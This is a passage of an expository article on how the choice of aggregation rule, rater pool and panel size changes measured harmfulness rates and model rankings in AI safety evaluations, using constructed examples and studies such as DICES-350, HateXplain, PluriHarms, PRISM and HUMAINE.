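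The share of unsure answers also depends on the rating form. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. They recommend offering raters one and recording how often they use it. Without it, raters with no opinion must still choose a side, and their guesses count towards the rate as judgements.

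### Objections below the majority

Majority vote ignores objections from fewer than half of the raters, while the mean rule counts them, so the two rates can be far apart. If "unsure" counts as safe, the mean rule gives a harmfulness rate of 33% for DICES-350. With that mean, the majority-vote rate could be almost anything from zero to 66%. If a third of the raters objected to every conversation, the majority-vote rate would be zero. If just over half objected to 65% of the conversations and nobody objected to the rest, it would be 65%. In general, a mean rate of *m* is compatible with majority-vote rates from 2*m* − 1 to 2*m*, within the limits of 0 and 100%.

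In *X-AgentRed* (2026), a test of AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol had a harmful-outcome rate of 50.0% when either of two AI judges could label an outcome harmful and 19.6% when both had to agree. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) takes a majority vote of five AI judges, and 11.6% of its verdicts on whether a response was harmful came from a 3–2 split. Replacing one judge could reverse any of those verdicts, but the final labels don't show which verdicts were split.

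An evaluator who sees the results before choosing a rule can also pick a flattering one. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which presents a method for restoring the safety of retrained models, compares five rules for combining the verdicts of three AI judges. One rule gave a reply the desirable label if any judge did. On the smallest models, this rule made the method look better than majority vote did, but the researchers chose majority vote for their main results.

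In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the standards that the DICES-350 raters had applied, to find out which human objections majority vote discards. A language model marked which concepts were present in each conversation, such as a false claim presented as true or a chatbot changing the subject. The researchers then fitted a short list of rules to a rater's labels, each rule a combination of concepts. The fitted model predicts "unsafe" if a conversation matches any rule and "safe" otherwise.

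They also fitted rules to the majority vote within each demographic group and compared them with the rules fitted to the majority vote of all raters. Most groups had their own rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The rules explained fewer of these disagreements for women, White raters, Generation Z and college graduates. These were the largest groups in their categories, so their views were already closer to the overall vote.

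Comparing rater groups suggests what they disagree about. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked if the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College graduates objected to a reply about tea for a cough that could pass for medical advice, but raters with no more than a high-school education labelled it safe.

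The study is more useful for finding possible lost objections than for counting them. Oesterling and colleagues report an accuracy of over 80%, but they tested on AI judges, whose labels may be easier to predict than people's. Their 43,050 human ratings match the total for all 123 original raters, so they appear to include the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for poor work. The rules can only give reasons for calling something unsafe, so the method can't find replies that the majority flagged but a group considered harmless.

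Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's list, so that a conversation counts as unsafe if any group's rule matches. This would work much like an any-rater rule with groups in place of raters. Each added group would tend to raise the harmfulness rate and could not lower it.

Some of the discarded objections don't reflect a different view of safety. Oesterling and colleagues compared individual raters' labels with the experts' and found that some raters had misunderstood the task, marking a conversation as unsafe because of what the user said even if the chatbot's reply was harmless. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting the user, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts labelled such replies safe, but the written policy doesn't specify whether they are acceptable. Majority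 vote treats all these objections alike, though better instructions would fix the misunderstandings and a clearer policy would settle some of the other cases.

In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that common ways of aggregating safety labels erase differences between groups defined by combinations of traits. They add that these methods do not remove the contradictions in the data.

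### Hate speech or merely offensive?

Whether raters disagree can depend on where an evaluator draws the line between safe and unsafe. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social-media posts (not model outputs). Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these (42.6%), the split was between hate speech and offensive, so the raters would agree if both labels counted as unsafe.

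Those 405 posts make up about 21% of the test set. The raters were unanimous about them if both hate speech and offensive posts count as unsafe, but split two to one on every one of them if only hate speech counts, in which case each label would depend on a single vote.

Muhumuza and colleagues argue that the raters had different thresholds for hate speech and were not simply careless. The raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels, so their highlights can be compared. The overlap between two raters is the number of words both highlighted divided by the number at least one highlighted. It averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. This is good evidence against careless reading, though a rater can find the right words and still misunderstand the definition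 of hate speech.

The claim that disagreement concentrates at the boundary between hate speech and offensive language is less convincing. Raters disagreed on 68% of the posts labelled offensive, compared with 51% of those labelled hate speech and 36% of those labelled normal. But "offensive" is the middle category, so random one-step mistakes in either direction would also produce the most disagreement there. At least one rater chose "normal" for 57% of the split posts, so raters disagreed more often about whether a post was harmful at all than about how harmful it was.

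With three raters per post, a two-to-one split could also mean that one person misread the post, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. HateXplain has no demographic information about its raters, so nobody can check whether the dissenters share a background.

The labels also affect classifiers trained on them. One trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of the unanimous posts but only 58% of the split ones. When it mislabeled a post on the boundary between "hate speech" and "offensive", it still gave its answer an average probability of 71%. Some of these errors are inevitable, because a different third rater could have changed the majority label. Training on the share of votes for each label did not significantly improve accuracy on the split posts. An automated grader built this way would assign high probabilities to its labels even on posts where its human raters disagreed.

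### Leaving out inconsistent raters

Evaluators often remove unreliable raters before counting votes, and this can change the result as much as the voting rule does. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect on *PluriHarms*, whose harm ratings run from 0 to 100.

They sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this variance by the variance in random sets of the same size drawn from that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary about as much within the theme as in a random set. A lower ratio counts as more consistent rating.

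The researchers then split the annotators at the median ratio. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took a majority vote, with 50 on the scale as the cut-off for "harmful". They did this with all annotators, with the more consistent half and with the less consistent half. Compared with the full pool, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent annotators voted, and for 11 prompts (7%) when only the less consistent annotators voted.

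The paper's abstract reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips a higher share of the labels, 18.6%. It doesn't explain the difference, but the 17 and 11 prompts that changed in the two comparisons add up to 28, which is 18.7% of 150. If no prompt changed in both, this is the share of prompts on which the two halves disagree. Removing the less consistent half changes 11% of the labels.

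The more consistent annotators also gave higher harm ratings, by 13 points on average. The 17 changes that came from using only their ratings were therefore probably mostly from "safe" to "harmful", and the 11 that came from using only the less consistent annotators were probably mostly from "harmful" to "safe", although the paper does not report the directions. If all the changes went in these directions, the harmfulness rate would rise by 11 points with only the more consistent annotators and fall by 7 with only the less consistent ones.

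An ordinary safety test would probably show fewer changes, because *PluriHarms* favours borderline cases by design, with a target of 64% of prompts from the middle three of 11 harm levels. Removing a random half of the annotators would also change some labels, but the simulation does not include that comparison.

The consistency measure may also partly reflect strictness. Suppose a theme contains ten prompts, from mildly to extremely harmful. A strict rater scores all ten at 100 and prompts on other themes lower. Their ratings don't vary within the theme, so their ratio is 0. A milder rater gives 100 to the worst five and 0 to the others, and rarely objects to anything outside the theme. Their ratings vary more within the theme than in a random set, so their ratio is above 1. Both raters apply a fixed standard, but the milder one looks inconsistent.

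Ghafouri and colleagues ran a more direct test that avoids this problem. They found three pairs of prompts in *PluriHarms* that made the same request in different words, and compared each annotator's two ratings. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. Individual harm ratings evidently contain a good deal of noise, which majority vote is supposed to remove.

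### Is majority vote a good noise filter?

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, combines three annotators' labels for each post by majority vote, which it describes as a common way to ensure the quality of subjective labels. Majority vote is easy to explain, since readers need no statistics to understand "most raters called this reply unsafe". It also limits each rater's influence on the score, because one careless or unusually strict person on a panel of five can't flag an output alone.

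To see how much noise aggregation can remove, suppose that 10% of a model's outputs are truly unsafe and that each of five raters errs at random 20% of the time. The measured rates would be as follows.

| Rule | Measured harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 15% |
| Mean rule | 26% |
| Any-rater rule | 71% |

All three rules overstate the true rate of 10%, because there are nine times as many safe outputs as unsafe ones and therefore more chances for a false alarm. Majority vote comes closest and would approach 10% with more raters, while the mean rule would stay at 26% however many were added.

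However, raters who never make mistakes could produce the same ratings. Suppose 80% of people sincerely object to a tenth of the outputs, and 20% sincerely object to each of the others. The mean rule's 26% is then the correct probability that a randomly chosen person finds a randomly chosen output harmful. A majority vote would ignore the 20% who object to each of the remaining 90% of outputs. Which rule is better depends on whether the minority votes are mistakes, and that can't be determined from the vote counts alone.

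With three to five anonymous raters per output, an evaluator has little besides the votes to distinguish sincere objections from random mistakes. A larger pool whose members rate many of the same outputs can show whether the same people keep objecting to the same kind of content. Asking raters the same question twice also helps, because they should repeat a sincere objection but usually won't repeat a random mistake. For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat.

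They argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because inconsistent answers persist among raters who pass attention checks and depend on the wording and type of content. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so an evaluator can't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

The content of the output also helps distinguish mistaken ratings from sincere disagreement. Dissent is probably a mistake if a chatbot gives working instructions for a bomb, but more likely to be sincere if it gives a conspiracy theorist an evasive answer.

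Repeating questions doesn't reveal every rater error. The DICES raters who judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's could make the same mistake each time and look consistent. Aroyo and colleagues had 104 ratings of every conversation, but they write that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater error and poor task design.

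## When does a change in the rate reverse the order of two models?

A change of rater pool or aggregation rule reverses the order of two models only if it shifts their rates by different amounts and the difference is larger than the original gap between them. In a hypothetical example, model A has a rate of 10% and model B 14%. If a stricter pool adds 6 points to A's rate and 1 point to B's, the order reverses, with A at 16% and B at 15%.

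### Changing the mix of raters

Under the mean rule, and with every rater judging the same outputs, a model's rate is a weighted average over groups of raters:

rate of a model = sum over groups of (group's share of the pool × share of the model's outputs that the group flags)

The gap between two models' overall rates is a weighted average of the gaps within each group of raters. If every group flags fewer of A's outputs than of B's, all of those gaps have the same sign, so reweighting the groups cannot make B look safer.

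If the groups disagree about which model is safer, the order depends on their weights. Here is a constructed case.

| | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 flags | 10% | 14% | A, by 4 points |
| Group 2 flags | 20% | 14% | B, by 6 points |

When group 2 makes up a fraction *w* of the pool, A's rate is 10 + 10*w* percent and B's stays at 14%, so the two are equal at *w* = 0.4. If group 2 is 20% of the pool, A's rate is 12% and it looks safer than B. If group 2 is 60% of the pool, A's rate is 16% and it looks less safe. In general, the order reverses when group 2's share passes A's lead in group 1 divided by the sum of that lead and B's lead in group 2, which here is 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4.

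This flip point doesn't change if a group becomes stricter with both models by the same amount. If group 2's flag rates were 30 percentage points higher, at 50% for A and 44% for B, the order would still flip at 40%.

When every group of raters considers the same model safer, the overall rate is guaranteed to agree only if both models also have the same mix of raters. In another constructed example, group 1 flags 10% of A's outputs and 12% of B's, and group 2 flags 30% and 32%, so both groups consider A safer. If group 2 supplies 80% of the ratings of A but only 20% of the ratings of B, the overall rate is 26% for A and 16% for B, so B appears safer. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can easily happen when an evaluator tests one model this year and another next year with newly recruited raters.

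Under majority vote, combining two groups of raters can reverse the order of two models, even when both groups rank the models the same way and the same people rate both. In a constructed example, two groups of equal size rate 100 outputs from each of two models, A and B. Twenty of A's outputs offend 90% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, and another twenty offend 20% of group 1 and 90% of group 2. Thirty of B's outputs offend 90% of both groups, and nobody objects to any other output. A majority vote within either group flags 20 of A's outputs and 30 of B's, so A looks safer. In the combined pool, 55% of raters object to each of A's forty outputs, so majority vote flags all forty and B looks safer. The mean rule gives A 22% and B 27% in each group and in the combined pool.

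### Post-stratification

Post-stratification uses the group formula to correct an unbalanced pool. The evaluator keeps each group's flagging rate but replaces its share of the pool with its share of a target population, such as the adults of a country. *Poststratification*, from the documentation of the statistical programming language Stan, gives the example of a university poll. Support for a proposal is 25% among undergraduates, 40% among graduate students and 80% among continuing-education students. The university has 20,000, 5,000 and 2,000 students in these groups, so the estimate is (0.25 × 20,000 + 0.4 × 5,000 + 0.8 × 2,000) / 27,000, or about 32%. The unadjusted poll would have given nearly the same answer, because its 649 respondents had almost the same mix as the student body.

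An equivalent method weights each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Suppose group 2 from the table above makes up 30% of the pool but half of the population. Each of its members gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67, and each member of group 1 gets 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71. Weighting raises A's score from 13% to 15% and leaves B's at 14%, so the order reverses without any new ratings.

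Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied these weights to the training data of classifiers for offensive tweets, copying the underrepresented group's labels until its share matched the population's. The labels came from simulated raters in a population that was half lenient and half strict. Classifiers trained on an unbalanced pool gave probabilities further from the true share of raters who objected, and copying the labels removed most of this error. Standard accuracy on yes/no predictions hardly differed between the balanced and unbalanced pools. An evaluator who looks only at yes/no labels could similarly miss an imbalance in the pool.

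When groups disagree about which of two models is safer, their order after post-stratification depends on the population chosen for the weights. If group 2 makes up 35% of a country's adults but half of a chatbot's users, A ranks as safer when ratings are weighted to match the country's adults, but B does when they are weighted to match the users. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) weights a ranking of 28 models to US and UK census figures, though its participants mostly judged general quality rather than harm.

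The method also needs enough raters in every group. Four age brackets, two sexes, five income brackets and fifty US states make 2,000 groups, and adding five levels of education would raise this to 10,000, according to Stan. Most would contain few raters or none. The usual remedy is a regression that estimates a separate effect for each age bracket, sex, income bracket and state, 61 effects in all, and adds the four that apply to a group to predict its rate. This simple form would miss effects that appear only when traits combine, which were the clearest group differences Homan and colleagues found in chatbot ratings. No weighting helps if the few raters from a group are unlike its other members.

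With majority vote, an evaluator can't get the combined rate by averaging the groups' separate rates. In the constructed example of the two groups with different objections, averaging would give A a rate of 20%, but the combined majority flags 40% of its outputs. The evaluator has to apply the weights to the individual votes on each output before counting them. With three raters per output, many outputs would have no votes from some groups.

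### Changing the aggregation rule

Two models can also swap ranks when the raters stay the same and only the aggregation rule changes. In a constructed example, models A and B each produce 100 outputs. Model A has 30 outputs that 40% of raters call unsafe, model B has 10 that every rater calls unsafe, and no rater calls the rest unsafe.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
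| Mean rule | 12% | 10% | B |
| Majority vote of the whole population | 0% | 10% | A |
| Any-rater rule with five raters (expected) | 27.7% | 10% | B |

The mean rule gives A 30 × 0.4 = 12 points. Majority vote gives it 0, because 40% is a minority. Under the any-rater rule, a random panel of five has a 92.2% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of flagging each of the 30 outputs. B scores 10% under all three rules because people agree about all its outputs.

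The order also depends on the share of people who object to the constructed model A's 30 contested outputs. If B stays fixed, A looks less safe than B once that share passes the following thresholds.

| Rule | A looks less safe than B if the share who object exceeds |
|---|---|
| Any-rater rule, five raters | 8% |
| Mean rule | 33% |
| Majority vote, three raters | 39% |
| Majority vote, five raters | 41% |
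| Majority vote, whole population | 50% |

All five rules rank A as safer if 5% of people object to A's contested outputs, and B as safer if 60% object. Between those rates, the ranking depends on the rule.

As with unanimous groups, none of these rules can reverse the order if, at every level of objection, A has no more outputs at or above that level than B has. Every rule here gives an output a score that stays the same or rises as more people object, so A's total can't exceed B's. The constructed models don't meet this condition, because A has more outputs that at least 40% of people call unsafe (30 against 10), but B has more that at least half call unsafe (10 against none). Whenever the counts cross like this, some pair of cut-offs will put the two models in opposite orders.

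In a small study of real responses, the results also depended on the counting rule, although the study measured acceptability rather than harm. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 107 prompts about contested local issues, each with three AI-written responses. Three people from a pool of 20 Malaysian participants judged each response acceptable or not, and could accept as many as they liked. The results for the three response positions were as follows.

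| Counting rule | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which it was the single winner | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Prompts on which most raters accepted it | 79 | 80 | 73 |
| Total acceptances | 212 | 220 | 193 |

The first response leads easily if each prompt has only one winner, but the second is slightly ahead by the other two ways of counting. The three responses are positions in a list, not competing models. The one-prompt lead in the middle row is too small to mean much.

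Ties may explain part of the first response's large lead. With three raters, a response can only get 0, 1, 2 or 3 acceptances, so many prompts will have joint winners. Chua and colleagues allow an arbitrary choice among them. Software that picks the first response when scores are equal would favour the first over the second and the second over the third, which is the order in the top row. The other two rows need no tie-break, so the contrast with them partly reflects how the single-winner rule handles ties.

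### Why three raters and five can give different orders

An evaluator rarely has the votes of the whole population, so majority vote depends on the size of the panel. If a fraction *h* of people object to an output, and an odd number *K* of raters judge it, the chance that most of them call it unsafe is

P(majority says "unsafe") = sum over *j* from (*K* + 1)/2 to *K* of C(*K*, *j*) × *h*^*j* × (1 − *h*)^(*K* − *j*)

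where C(*K*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* raters out of *K*. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, use an equivalent formula for the chance that a majority of labellers is correct. They note that the result improves with more labellers if each is right more than half the time, and gets worse if each is right less than half the time. The same arithmetic applies when the votes are sincere opinions: a larger panel is more likely to side with the larger camp.

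For each contested output of the constructed model A, *h* is 0.4. With three raters, the chance that a majority votes "unsafe" is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. With five, it is 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.317. Multiplying each probability by A's 30 contested outputs gives A's expected rate for that number of raters.

| Raters per output | Chance of flagging a contested output | Model A's expected rate | Model B's rate |
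|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 12.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 10.6% | 10% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 7 | 29.0% | 8.7% | 10% |
| 101 | about 2% | about 0.6% | 10% |
| Whole population | 0% | 0% | 10% |

A looks less safe than B with three raters and safer with five, although the outputs, the population and the rule are the same. With one rater, majority vote has the same expected rate as the mean rule. As the panel grows, the rate moves towards what a majority vote of the whole population would give. A three-rater majority vote still reflects some minority objections, because a minority in the population can be a majority on the panel. With three or five raters, the expected gap between A and B is about half a point, which chance could easily hide in a single evaluation.

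Panel size affects the other rules differently. Under the any-rater rule, A's expected rate rises from 23.5% with three raters to 27.7% with five and 29.8% with ten. Under the mean rule, it stays at 12% for any number of raters.

Using three raters per output is still common. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark that combines text and images in several languages, three bilingual raters mark each response as safe, unsafe or unsure. For *PolyGuard* (2025), a tool that filters unsafe text in 17 languages, researchers took the majority vote of three annotators on the safety of each sampled item. If one model's majority-vote rate comes from three raters and another's from five, the comparison mixes the effect of panel size with the difference between the models.

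The formula assumes that the raters on a panel vote independently of one another on a given output. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry, people who never talk to each other can still vote alike because they share evidence, concepts or surroundings. Raters on the same project share their instructions and perhaps their training. In the extreme case where five raters always cast the same vote, their panel's verdict is no more informative than one rater's.

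The reversal between three and five raters can disappear if the raters' votes are even modestly correlated. Suppose that all five raters cast the same vote on a fraction *c* of A's contested outputs, with a 40% chance that this vote is "unsafe", and vote independently on the rest. A's expected rate is then 12*c* + 9.5(1 − *c*) percent. This exceeds B's 10% when *c* is above about 0.19, and A then looks less safe than B with five raters as well.

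### When one pool is stricter about everything

A uniformly stricter pool of raters keeps the order of two models under the mean rule, but can reverse it under a threshold rule if one model has more outputs just below the cut-off.

In a constructed example with large pools of raters, model C has 20 outputs that 45% of a lenient pool call unsafe, and model D has 15 that 80% call unsafe. For every other output from either model, the share is 5%. In a stricter pool, each of these percentages is 10 points higher.

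| | Model C | Model D | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rule, lenient pool | 13% | 16.25% | C |
| Mean rule, strict pool | 23% | 26.25% | C |
| Majority vote, lenient pool | 0% | 15% | C |
| Majority vote, strict pool | 20% | 15% | D |

C's 20 contested outputs all rise from 45% to 55%, crossing 50%. D's 15 clear cases were already above 50%, and no other output comes close to it.

The result for the mean rule depends on every output being able to move by the full amount. The share of people who object can't fall below zero or rise above one, so Eckman and colleagues cut off their simulated raters' shifts at those limits. When they made the lenient raters more lenient and the strict raters stricter by the same amount, the share of "hate speech" labels rose even in a perfectly balanced pool. Few people saw hate speech in most of the tweets, so the lenient raters could hardly use the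 label less often, while the strict raters could use it much more.

The same limit can reverse a ranking under the mean rule. Suppose a pool of raters that is 15 points more lenient judges models A and B from the example about rules. Objections to A's 30 contested outputs fall from 40% to 25%, and objections to B's 10 fall from 100% to 85%. The other outputs stay at zero. A's rate drops from 12% to 7.5% and B's from 10% to 8.5%, so A now looks safer. Any uniform drop of more than 10 points has the same effect, up to the 40 points at which objections to A reach zero. When most outputs in a safety test are harmless, many will often be at the lower limit, so evaluators can't assume that uniform leniency will preserve the order.

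Stricter raters probably don't raise the rate by the same amount for every output. Eckman and colleagues call a uniform shift an oversimplification and expect raters' characteristics to matter more for ambiguous text. If they are right, a stricter pool would raise the mean rate most for a model with many ambiguous outputs, and the order of two models could change even without a cut-off or a limit.

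### How large a gap resists reversal?

Two models with a large gap between their scores usually keep their order when the rater pool changes. In the constructed example of two rater groups that prefer different models, A led by 4 points in group 1 and B led by 6 in group 2, so the order flipped when group 2 passed 40% of the pool. If A had led by 24 points in group 1 instead, the order would have flipped only when group 2 passed 24 / (24 + 6), or 80%, of the pool.

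*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a majority-vote ranking changes when some raters drop out. It measures the ranking's stability as the average Kendall's tau between the ranking from all raters and the rankings from random subsets of them. Its first proposition is that stability must be below 1 if even one item's label depends on a single vote. But the proof sketch also requires the scores to be close together, and the proposition fails without that condition. For example, if two hypothetical models have rates of 10% and 40% on 100 outputs each, relabelling one output moves a rate by only one percentage point, which can't change their order.

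Their experiments support the version that includes small gaps. In simulations where up to 40% of the raters were adversarial, the error in majority-vote scores grew sharply, but the rankings stayed more than 98.8% accurate. Rankings became more sensitive to noise when the researchers made the simulated systems nearly equal in quality. They also tested ConvAbuse, a dataset of conversations with two chatbots in which eight annotators rated abuse. The labels were unanimous for 78.4% of the responses, and all three aggregation methods they tried gave the same, perfectly stable order, though this is evidence about only one pair of chatbots.

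If a new pool or rule relabels at most 3% of each model's outputs, the gap between two models' rates can change by at most 6 points, so models more than 6 points apart will keep their order. The gap changes by the full 6 points only if 3% of each model's outputs are relabeled, all from safe to unsafe for one model and all from unsafe to safe for the other. If a stricter pool only adds unsafe labels, the gap can change by at most 3 points.

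The mean rates alone aren't enough to work out how many labels could change. In an extreme constructed case, 45% of people object to every output of one model, while everyone objects to 1 in 100 outputs of the other and no one objects to the rest. The mean rule gives unsafe rates of 45% and 1%. A majority vote of the whole population gives 0% and 1%, which reverses the order despite the 44-point gap. Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but the size of the gap that can be reversed depends on how many outputs are near the cut-off.

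## Do published model rankings differ between groups of raters?

Different groups of raters ranked models differently by general preference in the two large studies that recorded who the raters were. Neither study had raters judge whether an answer was harmful. A direct test for safety would have several populations rate the same outputs of several models for harm, and a brief search found no such study.

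### PRISM: 21 models and raters from 75 countries

In November and December 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) had 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models. The models are now long out of date, so only the pattern of disagreement is still of interest.

Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. Participants got no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The ranking is based on 6,669 conversations from the 1,246 participants who had held equal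 numbers of each type. The average participant had rated 14 of the 21 models.

The ranking method treats every pair of answers to an opening message as a battle, so four answers make six battles. An answer wins if its score is more than 5 points higher, and a gap of 5 points or less counts as one win for each side. The method then uses these results in a random walk between models. Each step picks another model at random and moves to it with a probability equal to that model's win rate against the current one. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends at it in the long run.

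For example, suppose A beats B in 60% of battles, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 70%. A walker at A picks B half the time and then moves there with probability 0.4, so 20% of steps from A lead to B. Another 15% lead to C, and the remaining 65% stay at A. In the long run, the walker spends 47.7% of its time at A, 31.5% at B and 20.7% at C. Beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one because the walker is at the strong model more often.

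Kirk and colleagues preferred the random walk to Elo ratings. Elo ratings change after every match between models, so they depend on the order of the matches, and their absolute values can't be compared between separate samples of raters. The random walk has neither problem, and it doesn't score a model higher for appearing more often.

Compared with the overall ranking, palm-2 fell four places among participants in the United States, llama-7b fell seven places in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven places in Africa. These are among the largest shifts, so they are weak evidence of how far a typical model moves.

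Some of the movement is probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores of the top ten models were nearly even. The following table shows how few battles there are per pair of models in a small sample. The last column is the standard error of a 50% win rate, assuming all battles are independent. The true error is probably larger because one person supplies several battles.

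| Participants | Battles per pair of models | Standard error of a win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,246 | 168 | 4 points |
| 500 | 67 | 6 points |
| 100 | 14 | 13 points |
| 50 | 7 | 19 points |

The US and UK samples were each meant to include at least 300 people, which left about 900 or fewer for the rest of the world. The Asian and African samples may therefore not be much larger than 100, so a seven-place shift in either sample's ranking is weak evidence of a regional preference.

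### Different tastes or different topics?

Participants in PRISM chose what to talk about, so two groups can rank models differently even if they would judge every answer the same way. Suppose a model wins 70% of battles about religion and 40% of battles about travel, regardless of who rates them. If three quarters of a group's battles are about religion and the rest are about travel, the model wins 62.5% of them. It wins 47.5% in a group with the opposite split.

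Topics affected the ranking. The model zephyr-7b did very well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones did, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did. Differences between groups' rankings may therefore partly reflect what they discussed. Using equal numbers of each conversation type only partly corrects for this, because two groups can still discuss different controversies. Kirk and colleagues also compared men's and women's average scores for the same model on the same topic, but many of these comparisons had only a few participants.

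However, people do disagree when the topic is the same. In 40 cases, at least two participants rated the same answer to the same message, and the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. One model answered "yes" when asked whether God exists and got scores of 71, 17 and 17. In 44 other cases, two or more models gave one participant the same answer, and that person's scores differed by only 6 points on average. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because it is easy to score identical answers consistently within one conversation. Part of the 35-point difference also comes from people using the slider differently, which has little effect on the ranking because each battle compares two scores from the same person.

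The overall ranking does not seem to depend much on how Kirk and colleagues computed it. When they replaced the random walk with Elo ratings, average win rates, average scores and other methods, Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings was 0.8 to 1. With 21 models, a tau of 0.8 means that 21 of the 210 pairs are in opposite orders. The top and bottom of the ranking were fairly stable, but models in the middle moved. Changing the 5-point threshold for a tie had a similar effect. Rescaling each person's scores to remove differences in strictness left the order essentially unchanged.

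These checks used all the battles, including those from participants outside the balanced subset, but the two sets of battles gave closely matching rankings. The checks covered only the ranking for all participants together, so they don't show whether mistral-7b would still rise seven places in Africa under another method.

PRISM's rankings also differ from those of Chatbot Arena, a public website where anonymous visitors compare two models' answers. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 14 models that appeared in both by applying the random walk to a sample of 80 comparisons per pair of models from each source. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some open models, such as zephyr-7b, did significantly better. The two sources have different raters, but Arena visitors also ask more about coding and practical tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the raters from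 the effect of the topics.

### When a small panel chooses for everyone

A developer usually has to release one model to many kinds of users. Kirk and colleagues simulated this choice by letting a panel of participants pick its favourite model and then checking how much other participants liked it. They measured this liking, which they call "welfare", by the average rating a population gave the model and by how often its members rated the model highest when it was shown.

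The researchers drew random panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the representative US sample, as well as panels of 100 men, 100 White people and 100 people aged 45 or over. They repeated the draws many times and compared the full distributions of welfare. One way of drawing panels is clearly better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare, and more likely to reach some levels.

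Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Panels of men also did worse for the US population than panels drawn from everyone. But panels of White people seemed to do better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, while non-White participants were worse off. White people probably make up most of the US sample, so their satisfaction has the most weight in its average.

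No model was the participant's first choice in most of the conversations where it appeared. The US model with the best record was the first choice in 45% of its conversations, compared with the 25% expected if participants chose at random among the four answers.

The UK sample gave similar results, as did a version that estimated the missing ratings. However, a panel may choose a model that is bad for other people because its members like different answers or because they ask about different things, and this experiment can't distinguish between those explanations either.

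### HUMAINE: 28 models and 22 groups of raters

HUMAINE, the framework behind the census-weighted ranking by Petrova and colleagues, is newer and much larger. It covered 28 models and had 23,404 participants in the UK and the US. The researchers recruited 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country, and one person could belong to several.

Each participant talked to two unnamed models side by side about a topic of their choice, and both models received the same messages. After at least three turns, the participant said which model was better, or that they tied, on five dimensions:

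- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety
- overall winner

The first four came from a pilot study in which 514 people rated their experience of models on 30 scales. A factor analysis, which looks for scales that rise and fall together, suggested that people did not distinguish between most of the qualities these scales measured.

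Each of the 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. The 28 language models form 378 pairs, so each group made only about five to seven comparisons per pair, too few to rank the models reliably from its votes alone. Petrova and colleagues therefore fitted one statistical model to all the votes. It extends Bradley–Terry by allowing ties and letting a language model's strength vary with the rater's groups.

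For each dimension, every language model has a baseline skill. It also has an adjustment for each age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. The advantage of model A over model B for a particular rater is

η = (skill of A − skill of B) + (A's adjustments for this rater − B's adjustments for this rater) / √3

where a model's adjustments for a rater are the sum of those for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The probabilities of the three outcomes are

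- A wins: e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)
- tie: ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)
- B wins: e^−η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

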